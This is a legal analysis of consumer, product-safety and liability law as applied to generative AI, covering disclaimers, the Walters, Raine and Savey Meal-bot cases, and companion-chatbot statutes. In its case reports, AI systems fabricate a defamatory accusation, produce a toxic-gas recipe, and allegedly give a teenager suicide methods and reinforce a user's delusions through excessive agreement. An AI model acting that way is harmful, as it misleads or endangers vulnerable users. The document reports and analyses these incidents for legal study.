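The federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act bars a company that gives a written warranty on a consumer product from disclaiming the implied warranties, although the company can often limit them to the same period. The maker of an AI fridge with a one-year written warranty therefore can't sell it "as is". Some states, including Massachusetts, ban any exclusion of implied warranties on consumer goods. Courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable clause, and they presume that a limit on damages for injuries from consumer goods is unconscionable.

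These protections were written for goods, and the federal Act covers only tangible products, so a cloud chatbot subscriber may have no implied warranty for the provider to exclude. An "as is" clause that is unenforceable against a subscriber in Ireland could therefore defeat a claim by one in Texas.

An American seller that excludes its warranties can still be liable for deception. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) reports that every state has a statute against deceptive practices under which consumers can sue. But some states exempt whole industries, and two require consumers who lose to pay the defendant's legal fees.

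### When a warning corrects a false impression

A warning can prevent a business's conduct from being misleading if it changes what a reasonable person understands from everything the business did and said. The business then has no liability for misleading conduct to exclude.

The main Australian authority is the High Court's decision in *Butcher v Lachlan Elder Realty Pty Limited* (2004). A couple signed a contract to buy a waterfront house in Sydney for A$1.36 million, intending to move the swimming pool and resell the house. The estate agent's brochure included a survey diagram that wrongly showed the whole pool inside the boundary. The agent stated in small print on both sides of the brochure that it could not guarantee the information and that buyers should make their own enquiries. After the sale fell through, the couple sued the agent for misleading conduct and lost by three judges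 to two.

The majority asked what the agent's conduct as a whole conveyed, and treated the small print as part of that conduct rather than as a defence to misleading conduct. The diagram was plainly a surveyor's work, and nobody expects a suburban estate agent to verify land boundaries. The buyers were shrewd, had professional advisers and planned to spend a lot of money, so a reasonable person in their position would have read the whole brochure, which was short. The agent had therefore only passed on the seller's information, without endorsing it.

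Most of those facts are missing when a shop's chatbot answers a question about refunds. The shop is the source of its own policy and can easily check it. The customer may be making a $40 purchase on her phone, with no adviser. The majority accepted that a different test might suit inexperienced people who act in a rush without professional advice. A general assistant that quotes a named website fits *Butcher* better, since the user can see that the information comes from someone else.

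The position of the warning matters too. Mondaq's *When can a real estate agent be liable for statements* (2017) describes a later case in which a leading commercial agent put its disclaimer on pages 38 and 39 of a document whose front page named the agent as its author. The buyer said he had not seen the disclaimer, and the court distinguished *Butcher*. Leong's *Property buyer awarded $1.6M against a real estate agent* (2017) covers what appears to be the same case, in which the buyer won $1.6 million.

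The High Court was also less forgiving of small print in mass advertising. In *ACCC v TPG Internet* (2013), TPG had advertised broadband for $29.99 a month and said much less prominently that customers also had to take a home phone line for another $30. The court held that the dominant message was misleading even though the adverts contained the correct information.

The difference between the two cases partly reflects who was suing. According to the majority in *Butcher*, a court deciding a damages claim must look at what the business conveyed to that particular customer, given what she already knew. When a regulator seeks a penalty or an injunction, the court usually considers an ordinary member of the audience. The same warning could therefore defeat a claim by a software engineer who already understood hallucination but fail to protect the provider against the regulator.

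American courts also look at the overall impression. In *FTC v Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company had posted people cheques, usually for $3.50, with small print on the back saying that anyone who cashed one agreed to pay for internet access. A federal appeals court held that the mailing was deceptive even though the small print was true. The FTC's draft policy on output steering likewise gives little weight to notices buried in the terms of service.

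### Walters v OpenAI

Warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters v OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided on 19 May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary alleging that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

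The judge gave three independent reasons for ruling against him. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT produced fabricated output. According to AEI, ChatGPT's responses had also included statements that it could not open the link he gave it and had no information from the period when the lawsuit was filed. Within about 90 minutes, he knew the allegation was false.

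The second reason was that Walters did not prove fault. He did not show what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and the judge refused to treat releasing a fallible model as negligence in itself. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. He did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who described its efforts to prevent errors as industry-leading. The third reason was that Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damage, and he was not entitled to any other kind of damages. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, concludes that such a weak case offers only limited guidance.

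Part of the reasoning carries over to consumer law. A user who did not believe an answer will struggle to show that it misled her or caused her loss. In one respect a warning may matter more in a consumer case, because the person who reads it is the one who might suffer the loss, whereas Walters could not protect himself by reading a notice on Riehl's screen.

But the woman with the shorts believed her assistant and acted on its answer. A court considering what an ordinary user would understand could not assume that everyone has a journalist's experience of false outputs. The second reason doesn't apply to the general bans on misleading conduct in Australia and New Zealand, because they require neither negligence nor malice. The third reason would not defeat her claim either, because she spent $60 on a new pair.

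German courts have been less receptive to the argument that users should check AI answers themselves. In the Munich case about AI Overviews, Google labelled its summary as an AI overview but put further explanation behind a three-dot menu, according to LG München I. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* explains that the court did not excuse Google on the ground that users could check the sources, because the summary read as a complete answer and carried no visible warning that it might be unreliable. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google kept making the same argument after the ruling.

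The Georgia and Munich rulings conflict less on warnings than their outcomes suggest, because Riehl had seen repeated warnings and Google's users had not. The Hamm case is less helpful to businesses. Aesthetify argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes and would also look at the doctors' correct profiles on its website, but the court upheld the whole claim, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW.

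### Italy's case on DeepSeek's warnings

Italy's competition authority opened a case in April 2025 because it suspected that DeepSeek was not giving users enough information about the risk of hallucination. DeepSeek's chat page showed the words "Generated by AI, for reference only", in English even when the user wrote in Italian. The company replied that no AI provider had managed to eliminate hallucinations and that its users already had enough warning.

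DeepSeek nevertheless offered commitments to change its practice, which AGCM (2025) accepted in December 2025. A permanent banner in Italian below the chat box would tell users to always verify answers because the answers may contain inaccuracies. A similar notice would appear on the registration page, and another inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. DeepSeek also agreed to translate its terms into Italian and to work on reducing hallucinations. It had 90 days to do all this.

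The authority preferred the new wording because it was phrased as an instruction, used the word "always" and expressly mentioned inaccuracies. It considered the information measures sufficient on their own and welcomed the promised technical improvements as an addition.

AGCM closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. Its *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) announced the result on 30 April, along with similar outcomes for Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI. Mistral had argued, according to AGCM, that it already warned users in its help pages, terms and some answers, but it too agreed to a permanent notice below the chat window. If the companies break their commitments, the authority can reopen the cases and fine them up to about $11.6 million, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority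 closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

The decision imposes no duties on other providers, as GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* points out, but it is a useful guide to what a European regulator may accept. The authority wanted people to be able to choose sensibly whether and how to use the service, but it did not decide that a user who had seen the banner would lose her claim over a particular false answer.

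### Testing a typical disclaimer

Suppose an AI feature displays "AI can make mistakes, check important information" in small grey type below the chat box, and the company never asks users to accept this notice. The notice's legal effect depends on which law a customer relies on and what she asked the AI.

**Misleading conduct in Australia and New Zealand.** The disclaimer would probably not protect the shop whose chatbot denied the customer a refund. She asked the shop about her rights against it, and the disclaimer neither corrected the answer nor told her where to find the right one. It protects the provider of a general assistant more, especially on a complicated legal question that a sensible person would check elsewhere. The provider would be even better protected if the answer itself said that refund rights vary by country and linked to the local consumer agency.

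**Consumer guarantees in Australia and New Zealand.** The bans on contracting out don't invalidate the disclaimer, because it isn't worded as an exclusion. It is some evidence of what a reasonable customer could expect, but it doesn't identify a specific defect. If the woman with the bill assistant spent two minutes checking each of her bills, she would lose ten hours a year. The company could hardly answer her complaint by telling her to check them, because that is the assistant's job.

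As an on-screen notice, the disclaimer may not be a contract term. If the company copied it into its terms of use, it would describe the product and would probably survive a challenge under unfair contract terms law. If the company added "and we accept no liability for them", a court could review the addition.

Under the Digital Content Directive, the disclaimer does not validly lower the objective standard, because it names no particular characteristic that falls short of it and the customer never separately accepted it. The provider could still cite the disclaimer as one of many signs that people expect occasional errors.

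Under product liability law in the EU and Australia, a disclaimer telling users to check important information does little to defend an assistant that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, because it doesn't mention the danger and someone asking about a stain may not think of the answer as "important information". A New Zealand supermarket's recipe tool, Savey Meal-bot, likewise told people to use their own judgement. If a court found the assistant defective, the provider could argue that the user was partly at fault for not checking, which might reduce the user's compensation.

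The disclaimer's wording is close to that of the banner Italy's competition authority accepted from DeepSeek. If it were in Italian and permanently visible, it would probably give users enough general information about hallucination to satisfy Italian consumer law. The authority might want a stronger notice beside medical, legal or financial answers.

**United States law.** The sentence does not clearly exclude an implied warranty, so a provider that wants to exclude one needs separate words such as "as is". In a deception case, the sentence would help the provider most if the user had seen repeated warnings and had other reasons to doubt the answer, as in *Walters*. It would help much less if the provider advertised "answers you can trust" in large type on the same page.

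## Whether safety law reaches dangerous or distressing output

Generative AI output can injure people who follow it or harm people who only read it. Legislatures designed product safety regulation and product liability around physical goods. A New Zealand supermarket's recipe tool shows how these laws might apply to generative AI.

### The Savey Meal-bot

In mid-2023 the supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched the Savey Meal-bot, an online tool to help customers use up leftovers. Customers typed in what they had in the kitchen, and the tool composed a recipe using only those items, according to the NZ Herald. People soon started entering items that weren't food.

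Liam Hehir, a political commentator, had seen some of the tool's odd results on social media and wondered whether it had any safety checks, so he entered some household chemicals. The tool gave him a recipe for an "aromatic water mix" that would have released a toxic gas, and suggested serving it chilled. Newshub identified the gas as chloramine, but it was more widely reported as chlorine, as in the Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe*. Nobody appears to have made the drink.

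Hehir chose the ingredients himself and knew they were dangerous. He told Newshub that people shouldn't be too harsh on Pak'nSave, though he thought a check for dangerous combinations would have been easy to add.

The chain's parent company, Foodstuffs North Island, told Gizmodo that some people had used the tool "inappropriately and not for its intended purpose". It said customers had generated more than 35,000 recipes, and that its safeguards included rules against items that aren't ingredients. Those rules failed in Hehir's case. When Newshub tried the tool, it did not recognise most of what the reporters entered, so the company may have tightened the rules by then.

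Users had to confirm that they were at least 18 and would use the tool only to produce recipes. Pak'nSave notified them that no human had reviewed the recipes. According to SBS's *Supermarket chatbot raises eyebrows after generating toxic gas, poisonous jelly recipes*, the supermarket also made no representations, "to the fullest extent permitted by law", about a recipe's accuracy, reliability or suitability for consumption. Most people take that suitability for granted when a supermarket gives them a recipe.

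No New Zealand regulator appears to have taken public action, which is understandable because the worst known recipes came from people trying to produce them. The company's complaint about misuse would be much weaker if a customer had entered ordinary leftovers and received a recipe that said to keep cooked rice on the bench overnight.

### What New Zealand's consumer laws could have done

Under the Fair Trading Act, the minister can declare goods unsafe, which stops anyone from supplying them for 18 months. If there is still no safety standard for the goods after that, the minister can ban them indefinitely. The Act counts computer software as goods and gifts as a form of supply, so it would not matter that the tool was free.

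Before acting on foreseeable misuse, the minister must consider how likely, serious and frequent the injuries would be, what the supplier has done to prevent them, and whether the public interest favours action given the product's ordinary use. Pak'nSave had written rules against non-food items, so it had evidently foreseen this misuse, and the gas could have caused severe injury. But very few people would have drunk the mixture, and most of the 35,000 recipes were presumably harmless. A ban would have been hard to justify unless the company had refused to fix the tool.

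A product safety officer can act faster, suspending supply for up to three working days, renewable to a maximum of nine, if there is good reason to suspect that goods are unsafe and could cause serious harm. The notice goes to a person "in possession of goods", and the officer can also inspect premises and buy samples, so Parliament was plainly thinking of shops and warehouses.

A compulsory recall would have been an odd remedy too, because customers had nothing to return. In practice, the minister could have required Pak'nSave to stop supplying the dangerous version and to publish a warning. That might protect people better than an ordinary recall, because a change to a hosted tool reaches every user immediately, while a recalled ladder can stay in someone's garage for years.

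All of this depends on the tool counting as goods. The FTA also allows safety standards for services, but only for work on goods, buildings or land, and for transporting goods. The government could therefore set a standard for repairing a gas heater, but not for a chatbot service that tells people how to repair one.

The Consumer Guarantees Act (CGA) would have done little for the customer. If the tool counts as goods, it had to be safe, and a recipe for toxic gas is good evidence that it wasn't. But she paid nothing, so there is no price to refund. She could claim for damaged property, such as a ruined saucepan, but New Zealand law bars most damages claims for physical injury.

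The ban on misleading conduct looks more useful to a regulator because it applies whether the tool is a good or a service. A supermarket that supplies a recipe implies that the result is safe to eat. Hehir did not believe that, and given what he had typed in, a court would doubt that a reasonable customer would either. A customer could easily believe the advice about the rice, however, and the Commerce Commission could ask a court for an injunction before anyone fell ill.

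### Accident compensation and mental injury

If a customer had made the drink and damaged her lungs, New Zealand's accident compensation scheme would probably have covered her. The *Accident Compensation Act 2001* treats inhaling a gas on a specific occasion as an accident. The scheme would pay for treatment and most of her lost earnings.

Section 317 of that Act would then stop her from suing Pak'nSave for compensatory damages, whether she relied on negligence, the CGA or the FTA. She could still seek exemplary damages, which punish the defendant, but courts award these only for deliberate or reckless wrongdoing.

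The scheme serves customers well, but it removes one of the main reasons for a company to test its product. An Australian or European company has to consider what injured customers might win in court. In New Zealand, most of the legal pressure has to come from regulators, through bans, injunctions and prosecutions. Bad publicity also matters, and it seems to have been enough pressure in the case of the Savey Meal-bot.

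The scheme covers mental injury only when it results from a physical injury, certain sexual crimes or a sudden traumatic event at work. It usually won't cover people who develop a psychiatric illness after months of talking to a companion chatbot, but section 317 does not stop them from suing, because it applies only to injuries that the scheme covers. A New Zealander may therefore be able to claim damages from an AI company for psychosis but not for lung damage from a toxic gas. The claimant would still have to prove that the conversations caused the psychosis, which is much harder than proving that a gas caused lung damage.

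Families affected by self-harm could be worse off. The scheme withholds most payments for deliberate self-injury and suicide, except for some people who had a mental injury. The bar on damages may still apply to the physical injury, even if the scheme pays nothing for it.

It is also unclear whether the minister could ban a chatbot because it damages people's mental health. The FTA's safety powers refer to "injury to any person" without defining injury. A recognised psychiatric illness could reasonably count, but a minister who acted on that basis would be doing so without precedent.

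### The safety-defect test in Australia

Australia has no such general bar, so private claims against manufacturers matter more. Under section 9 of the Australian Consumer Law (ACL), a court deciding whether goods are as safe as people are entitled to expect looks at:

- how, and for what purposes, the manufacturer marketed them
- their packaging and any instructions or warnings
- what people might reasonably do with them
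- when the manufacturer supplied them.

These factors would make a companion app easier to challenge than a general writing tool. A company that advertises an app as a friend for lonely people should expect some users to be in distress. Those users are surely entitled to expect that the app won't encourage them to hurt themselves, and a notice about factual mistakes doesn't warn them of that danger.

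The claimant must also have suffered an injury. According to the Australian Treasury, the Competition and Consumer Act's definition of "personal injury" excludes an impairment of someone's mental condition unless it is a recognised psychiatric illness. Major depression would qualify, but fright or humiliation would not.

Courts have not yet tested whether a claimant can recover for lesser distress. The Treasury cites the legal scholar Michael Guihot, who argues that the rules might cover it in an appropriate case because courts have interpreted "loss or damage" in the ACL broadly. Section 138 supports his argument a little, because it refers to "injuries" without using the defined term. But a person must suffer an injury before she can recover the resulting loss, so a broad reading of "loss" doesn't obviously help someone whose only complaint is that a chatbot upset her.

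The consumer guarantees may give a the subscriber to a companion app a better basis for a claim. In *Moore v Scenic Tours* (2020), which the Treasury also cites, floods disrupted a European river cruise and the passengers spent much of their holiday on buses. The High Court of Australia allowed damages for disappointment and distress because the operator had breached the guarantees. Like the passengers, the subscriber has paid for an enjoyable experience. She could rely on the guarantees for services, so it would matter less that a cloud chatbot is probably not a good. But she would have to show a breach, such as a lack of due care, and a single unpleasant conversation might not be enough.

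### Why Australian recalls and standards stop at goods

An Australian minister can order a recall if consumer goods will or may cause injury, even when there is no imminent risk of death or serious harm. A supplier that recalls goods voluntarily must notify the minister within two days. The Treasury says no recall has yet been based on a risk of psychological injury, though it thinks one may be possible. It also warns that compulsory recalls take so many resources that they suit only the most serious cases.

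The minister can also set mandatory safety standards covering how goods are designed and made, the tests they must pass and the warnings they carry. A standard for talking dolls, for example, could require each model to respond safely in a set of long test conversations about self-harm before it goes on sale.

The power to set safety standards covers only goods and "product-related services" such as installation and repair. These services can make a safe product dangerous, as when an installer wires an oven badly. A subscription chatbot does no work on a product, so if it is legally a service, no safety standard can apply to it.

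A doll could therefore be recalled for its words when a website producing the same words could not. The Treasury has suggested that Parliament expressly list digital products as goods. If the list included cloud chatbots, the minister could probably recall them, ban them and set standards for them. Parliament should debate that as a significant expansion of public power.

### Product safety regulation in the EU

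The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, requires companies to supply only safe consumer products and allows national authorities to order withdrawals and recalls. It covers risks that more specific EU rules leave out.

The regulation defines a product as "any item" that consumers are likely to use, whether or not they pay for it. The definition does not mention stand-alone software but arguably includes it, because companies assessing a product must consider "non-embedded items" that change how the product works, most obviously a separate app. They must also assess the product's learning and predictive functions. On the other hand, the EU expressly named software in its new Product Liability Directive (PLD) in 2024 and could have done the same here. A recital also excludes services as such, although the regulation covers products that consumers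 receive as part of a service.

Product safety law covers a talking doll and probably covers a downloaded companion app. Whether it covers a chatbot that runs entirely on a company's servers is doubtful. The EU's AI Act does not resolve this. It describes the General Product Safety Regulation as a safety net for AI systems "related to products", which fits the doll better than the chatbot.

The regulation is clearer about mental health. Its recitals use the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental well-being, and mention the risk that connected products pose to the mental health of vulnerable consumers, especially children. Recitals don't create duties, but these make it hard to argue that "health" in the regulation means only physical health. A regulator can also act on a risk before anyone has a diagnosis, whereas a person suing for psychological harm under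 the PLD must show that the harm is medically recognised.

The AI Act may be the better tool for stand-alone chatbots. It bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit a person's age or disability, to distort behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, including psychological harm. But a regulator would have to prove manipulation or exploitation as well as danger, and a recipe tool that suggests a poisonous drink neither manipulates nor exploits the user.

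### The US Consumer Product Safety Commission

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission can set standards, ban hazardous products and order recalls. The *Consumer Product Safety Act* defines a consumer product as an "article, or component part thereof", made or distributed for consumers to use. Software that controls a space heater or a chatbot in a doll is easy to treat as part of the product that contains it. A cloud chatbot is hard to describe as an article, and the Act has no clause about software.

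The Act does not settle whether distress is an injury. It covers a risk of "death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness". A product that contributed to suicides would create a risk of death, so the agency would not need to answer that question, but it would for a product that caused anxiety or dependence without physical harm. The agency's work has overwhelmingly concerned physical hazards such as fire, choking and electric shock.

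Private lawsuits have become the main test in the United States of whether product safety rules apply to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the court let one such case proceed, and the parties later settled. A larger group of cases against OpenAI has followed.

### The Raine family's allegations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the claims include wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

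The family alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods and offered to help him write a suicide note. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they attribute this to decisions that OpenAI made about the product, mainly in four areas:

- *Testing.* OpenAI allegedly rushed its review of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, and tested it almost entirely with single questions even though it had designed the model for long conversations.
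- *Long conversations.* The safeguards allegedly weakened as a conversation went on.
- *Rules on self-harm.* OpenAI allegedly relaxed its instructions to the model twice before Adam's death.
- *Memory.* ChatGPT allegedly kept what Adam told it but did not treat the accumulating evidence as an emergency.

The complaint's allegation about testing relies on a document that OpenAI published with a later model, GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% on questions about self-harm instructions when OpenAI asked them one at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. This large drop supports the claim that testing with single questions missed something important. Companies usually choose difficult test questions, so the result doesn't mean that the model failed in a quarter of real conversations about self-harm.

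OpenAI also published a blog post on the day the family sued, saying that in long interactions "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The family calls this an admission that OpenAI knew of the flaw and hid it. The post shows that OpenAI knew this by August 2025. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time", which does not establish what it knew while Adam was using ChatGPT.

The argument that OpenAI relaxed its rules is more mixed. From 2022, OpenAI's guidelines told the model to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024 a new rulebook told it to give users with mental health problems a space to "feel heard", encourage them to seek support, and not end the conversation. In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care. The complaint contrasts this with the rule for copyrighted material, under which the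 model still had to refuse requests.

The 2022 rule, as the family quotes it, covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that they describe. The 2025 version still said that the model must not encourage or enable self-harm. It may also be reasonable to let a distressed person keep talking, since a flat refusal might leave them more isolated. The comparison with copyright is stronger evidence of a design defect, because it suggests that OpenAI could build a firm refusal and chose where to use one.

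California law gives the family two ways to argue that the design was defective. A product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Alternatively, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If the court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI might have to justify its decision to have the model continue the conversation.

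### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its November 2025 answer to his family's complaint, it said his chat history showed that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). According to AEI, OpenAI also said that its model had refused to answer many of his questions about self-harm.

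The referrals help OpenAI show that its safeguards were operating. They may also help the family, who can argue that a system that detected the danger 100 times should have done something more effective than repeating the referral. A jury would need to see the full conversations to judge which account is more accurate.

OpenAI's second defence is that Adam misused ChatGPT. It argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his "unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). OpenAI's terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to treat output as their only source of truth. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

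The claim that Adam's use was unforeseeable is the weakest part of that defence. OpenAI had written detailed instructions for handling conversations about suicide, so it expected some users to raise the subject. A term forbidding such questions also does little to protect a teenager in crisis, who is unlikely to read the terms of use. The warning about relying on output is mainly about accuracy, but the family complains that accurate information and sympathetic conversation made Adam less safe.

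Causation may be a better defence. American courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which can break the link between a defendant's conduct and the death. The family will argue that Adam's death was a foreseeable result of the design. They point out that his use grew from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025. This is consistent with their claim that he was growing dependent on ChatGPT, but he may also have turned to it more often because he was getting worse.

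Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company such as OpenAI that developed or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still raise other defences, including causation and the fault of others.

### Where the American cases stand

In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the San Francisco Superior Court brought the Raine suit together with 11 others on 3 February 2026. OpenAI supported the move and the Raine family opposed it. The judge paused all 12 cases, including any ruling on whether the claims were legally valid, until a coordinating judge took over.

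The lawyers who asked for coordination allege the same defects across the cases: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, excessive agreement with the user, constant prompts to continue and round-the-clock availability. One case involves a killing as well as a suicide. Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself, and her estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. The son's estate has brought a parallel suit, which OpenAI has failed to stop, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

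Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. On 16 October the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits that it expects to join the coordinated cases. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and people who say ChatGPT caused their psychosis brought the other two. No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI is liable in any of the coordinated cases.

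As in *Garcia*, some of these design features are easier to separate from the chatbot's words than others. A company can limit a chatbot's memory without deciding what it may say, but users experience excessive agreement only through its answers.

Other claimants are suing over bad advice, so their cases are closer to the mushroom encyclopedia case. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. OpenAI can argue that these claims, like the mushroom hunters', are about information. The claimants can answer that ChatGPT, unlike a book,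 produced instructions for one particular patient.

Some suits concern harm to people who never used the chatbot. After a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Consumer law gives these victims little help because they bought and read nothing, so their claims rest mostly on ordinary negligence and product liability.

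The litigation has had some effect without a verdict. Claims Journal reports that after the Raine suit, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents whose teenager may be in distress. The company may already have been planning some of these changes, but the timing suggests that the suit at least sped them up.

### Laws written for companion chatbots

Some American states have passed laws for companion chatbots. California's SB 243 covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, like the shop's refund chatbot, and a recipe tool such as the Savey Meal-bot would not fit the definition. New York has a similar but shorter law.

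| | California's SB 243 | New York's companion law |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | If a reasonable person could be misled | At the start of a conversation and at least every three hours |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services | A protocol with reasonable efforts to detect and address it, including referrals |
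| Extra protection for children | Reminders to take a break every three hours, and measures against sexual content | None |
| Enforcement | An injured person can sue for the greater of her actual loss or $1,000 per violation | The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

These laws avoid several problems with the older ones. Nobody has to decide whether a chatbot is an article, a good or a service, and a company has to act before anyone is hurt. Under SB 243, a user can sue because the company had no protocol, which is much easier to prove than a defect in a language model. The user still has to show that the violation injured them.

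The duties are modest. If OpenAI's figure is right, ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, so a rule that required only referrals would have changed little for him. SB 243 also requires a protocol for preventing the harmful content, but as enacted it does not set a maximum failure rate or require testing in long conversations, so a company could publish a sensible protocol that works in short exchanges but fails after several hours.

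The special rules for children apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor, so companies have little reason to find out. A teenager who enters a false birthday may not get the break reminders. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Those figures will show how often chatbots detected that a user was in danger, but not how often they failed to.

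## What regulators have enforced so far

Most of the AI cases that consumer regulators have finished concern companies' claims about their AI, including its price, features and accuracy. Cases about AI output are newer and mostly undecided. The best-documented dispute over company claims involves Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and does not depend on Copilot's output.

### Microsoft's price rise in Australia

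On 31 October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot to its Australian Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans, which also include Word, Excel and online storage. The annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for a Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for a Family plan. Subscribers could avoid the increase by moving to a "Classic" plan, which had the old features and price but no Copilot. But Microsoft did not mention the Classic plans in its two emails to subscribers or in the blog post announcing the increase. Subscribers saw the offer only after selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page.

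The ACCC sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in October 2025, alleging that they misled about 2.7 million customers. It is seeking penalties, injunctions and redress for those affected. Some consumers found the Classic plan while cancelling and reported it to the ACCC, which also read discussions on forums such as Reddit.

Ten days after the ACCC sued, Microsoft apologised to Australian subscribers by email and offered refunds, AAP reported. Customers who switched to a Classic plan could get back the difference in price. The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, welcomed the offer but said it was not a settlement and that the case would continue, according to Office Watch.

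Microsoft has since filed its defence. According to Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), Microsoft accepts that it sent the emails and did not mention the Classic plans in them. It argues that subscribers expect software to keep changing, and that delivering new features is "the essence of a subscription software model". It also describes the Classic plan as a retention offer for customers who are about to leave. Microsoft says it had no need to tell everyone about the plan because it would receive no further AI updates and would eventually end.

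Maddocks, an Australian law firm, thinks Microsoft will have difficulty with these arguments. Explaining why Copilot belongs in the subscription does not excuse telling customers that they have two choices when they have three. The January 2025 blog post that Microsoft relies on also weakens its retention argument, because in it Microsoft told existing subscribers that they could switch to the Classic plans for a limited time. If any subscriber could switch, Microsoft had not reserved the offer for people who were leaving. The post does help Microsoft against a customer who read it, but a subscriber who has just received a renewal email has little reason to look for a blog post.

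The argument about subscriptions could matter to other AI companies, because a provider that replaced the model behind a chatbot might also say that its subscribers pay for constant change. But the court may not need to decide that, because the ACCC objects to how Microsoft described its customers' options, not to the addition of Copilot. The court appears not to have given judgment by early December 2026.

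### The same price rise in New Zealand and Europe

In New Zealand, the Microsoft 365 Family plan went up from NZ$179 to NZ$229. Consumer NZ told readers in November 2024 how to opt out, and formally complained to the Commerce Commission in January 2025. Gelling (2025), in *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator*, reports that the Commission wrote to Microsoft NZ in April, "reminding them of their obligations under the Fair Trading Act". The Commission told Consumer NZ that it did not intend to investigate further at that stage. In October, Consumer NZ's members were still reporting that Microsoft had not changed how it described its plans.

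Microsoft apologised to New Zealand subscribers and offered refunds only after the ACCC sued it in Australia. interest.co.nz's *Refund and apology for Kiwi Microsoft 365 subscribers pushed to sign up* quotes the apology: "We fell short of our standards here." The refunds were for subscribers who had renewed after 30 November 2024 and wanted to switch plans. One reader commented under the article that the email quoted only Australian prices and that its button for changing plans didn't work. The Commission does not appear to have taken the matter any further.

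The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own investigation on 27 July 2026. According to its *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA is examining whether Microsoft's Irish company gave customers clear information about their options and the difference in cost before they renewed. It is still gathering evidence, has made no finding and expects to publish an update by the end of the year.

A month earlier, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) had announced an investigation into the same price rise. It suspects that Microsoft explained the change piecemeal and moved customers to the more expensive plan by default. The authority is also considering whether this was an aggressive practice, because it may have unduly restricted customers' freedom of choice.

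Differences in the law explain little of this. The general bans on misleading conduct in Australia and New Zealand use almost the same words, and British and Italian law also prohibit misleading omissions. New Zealand does not seem to have lacked evidence either, since Consumer NZ had given the Commission its research nine months before the ACCC sued.

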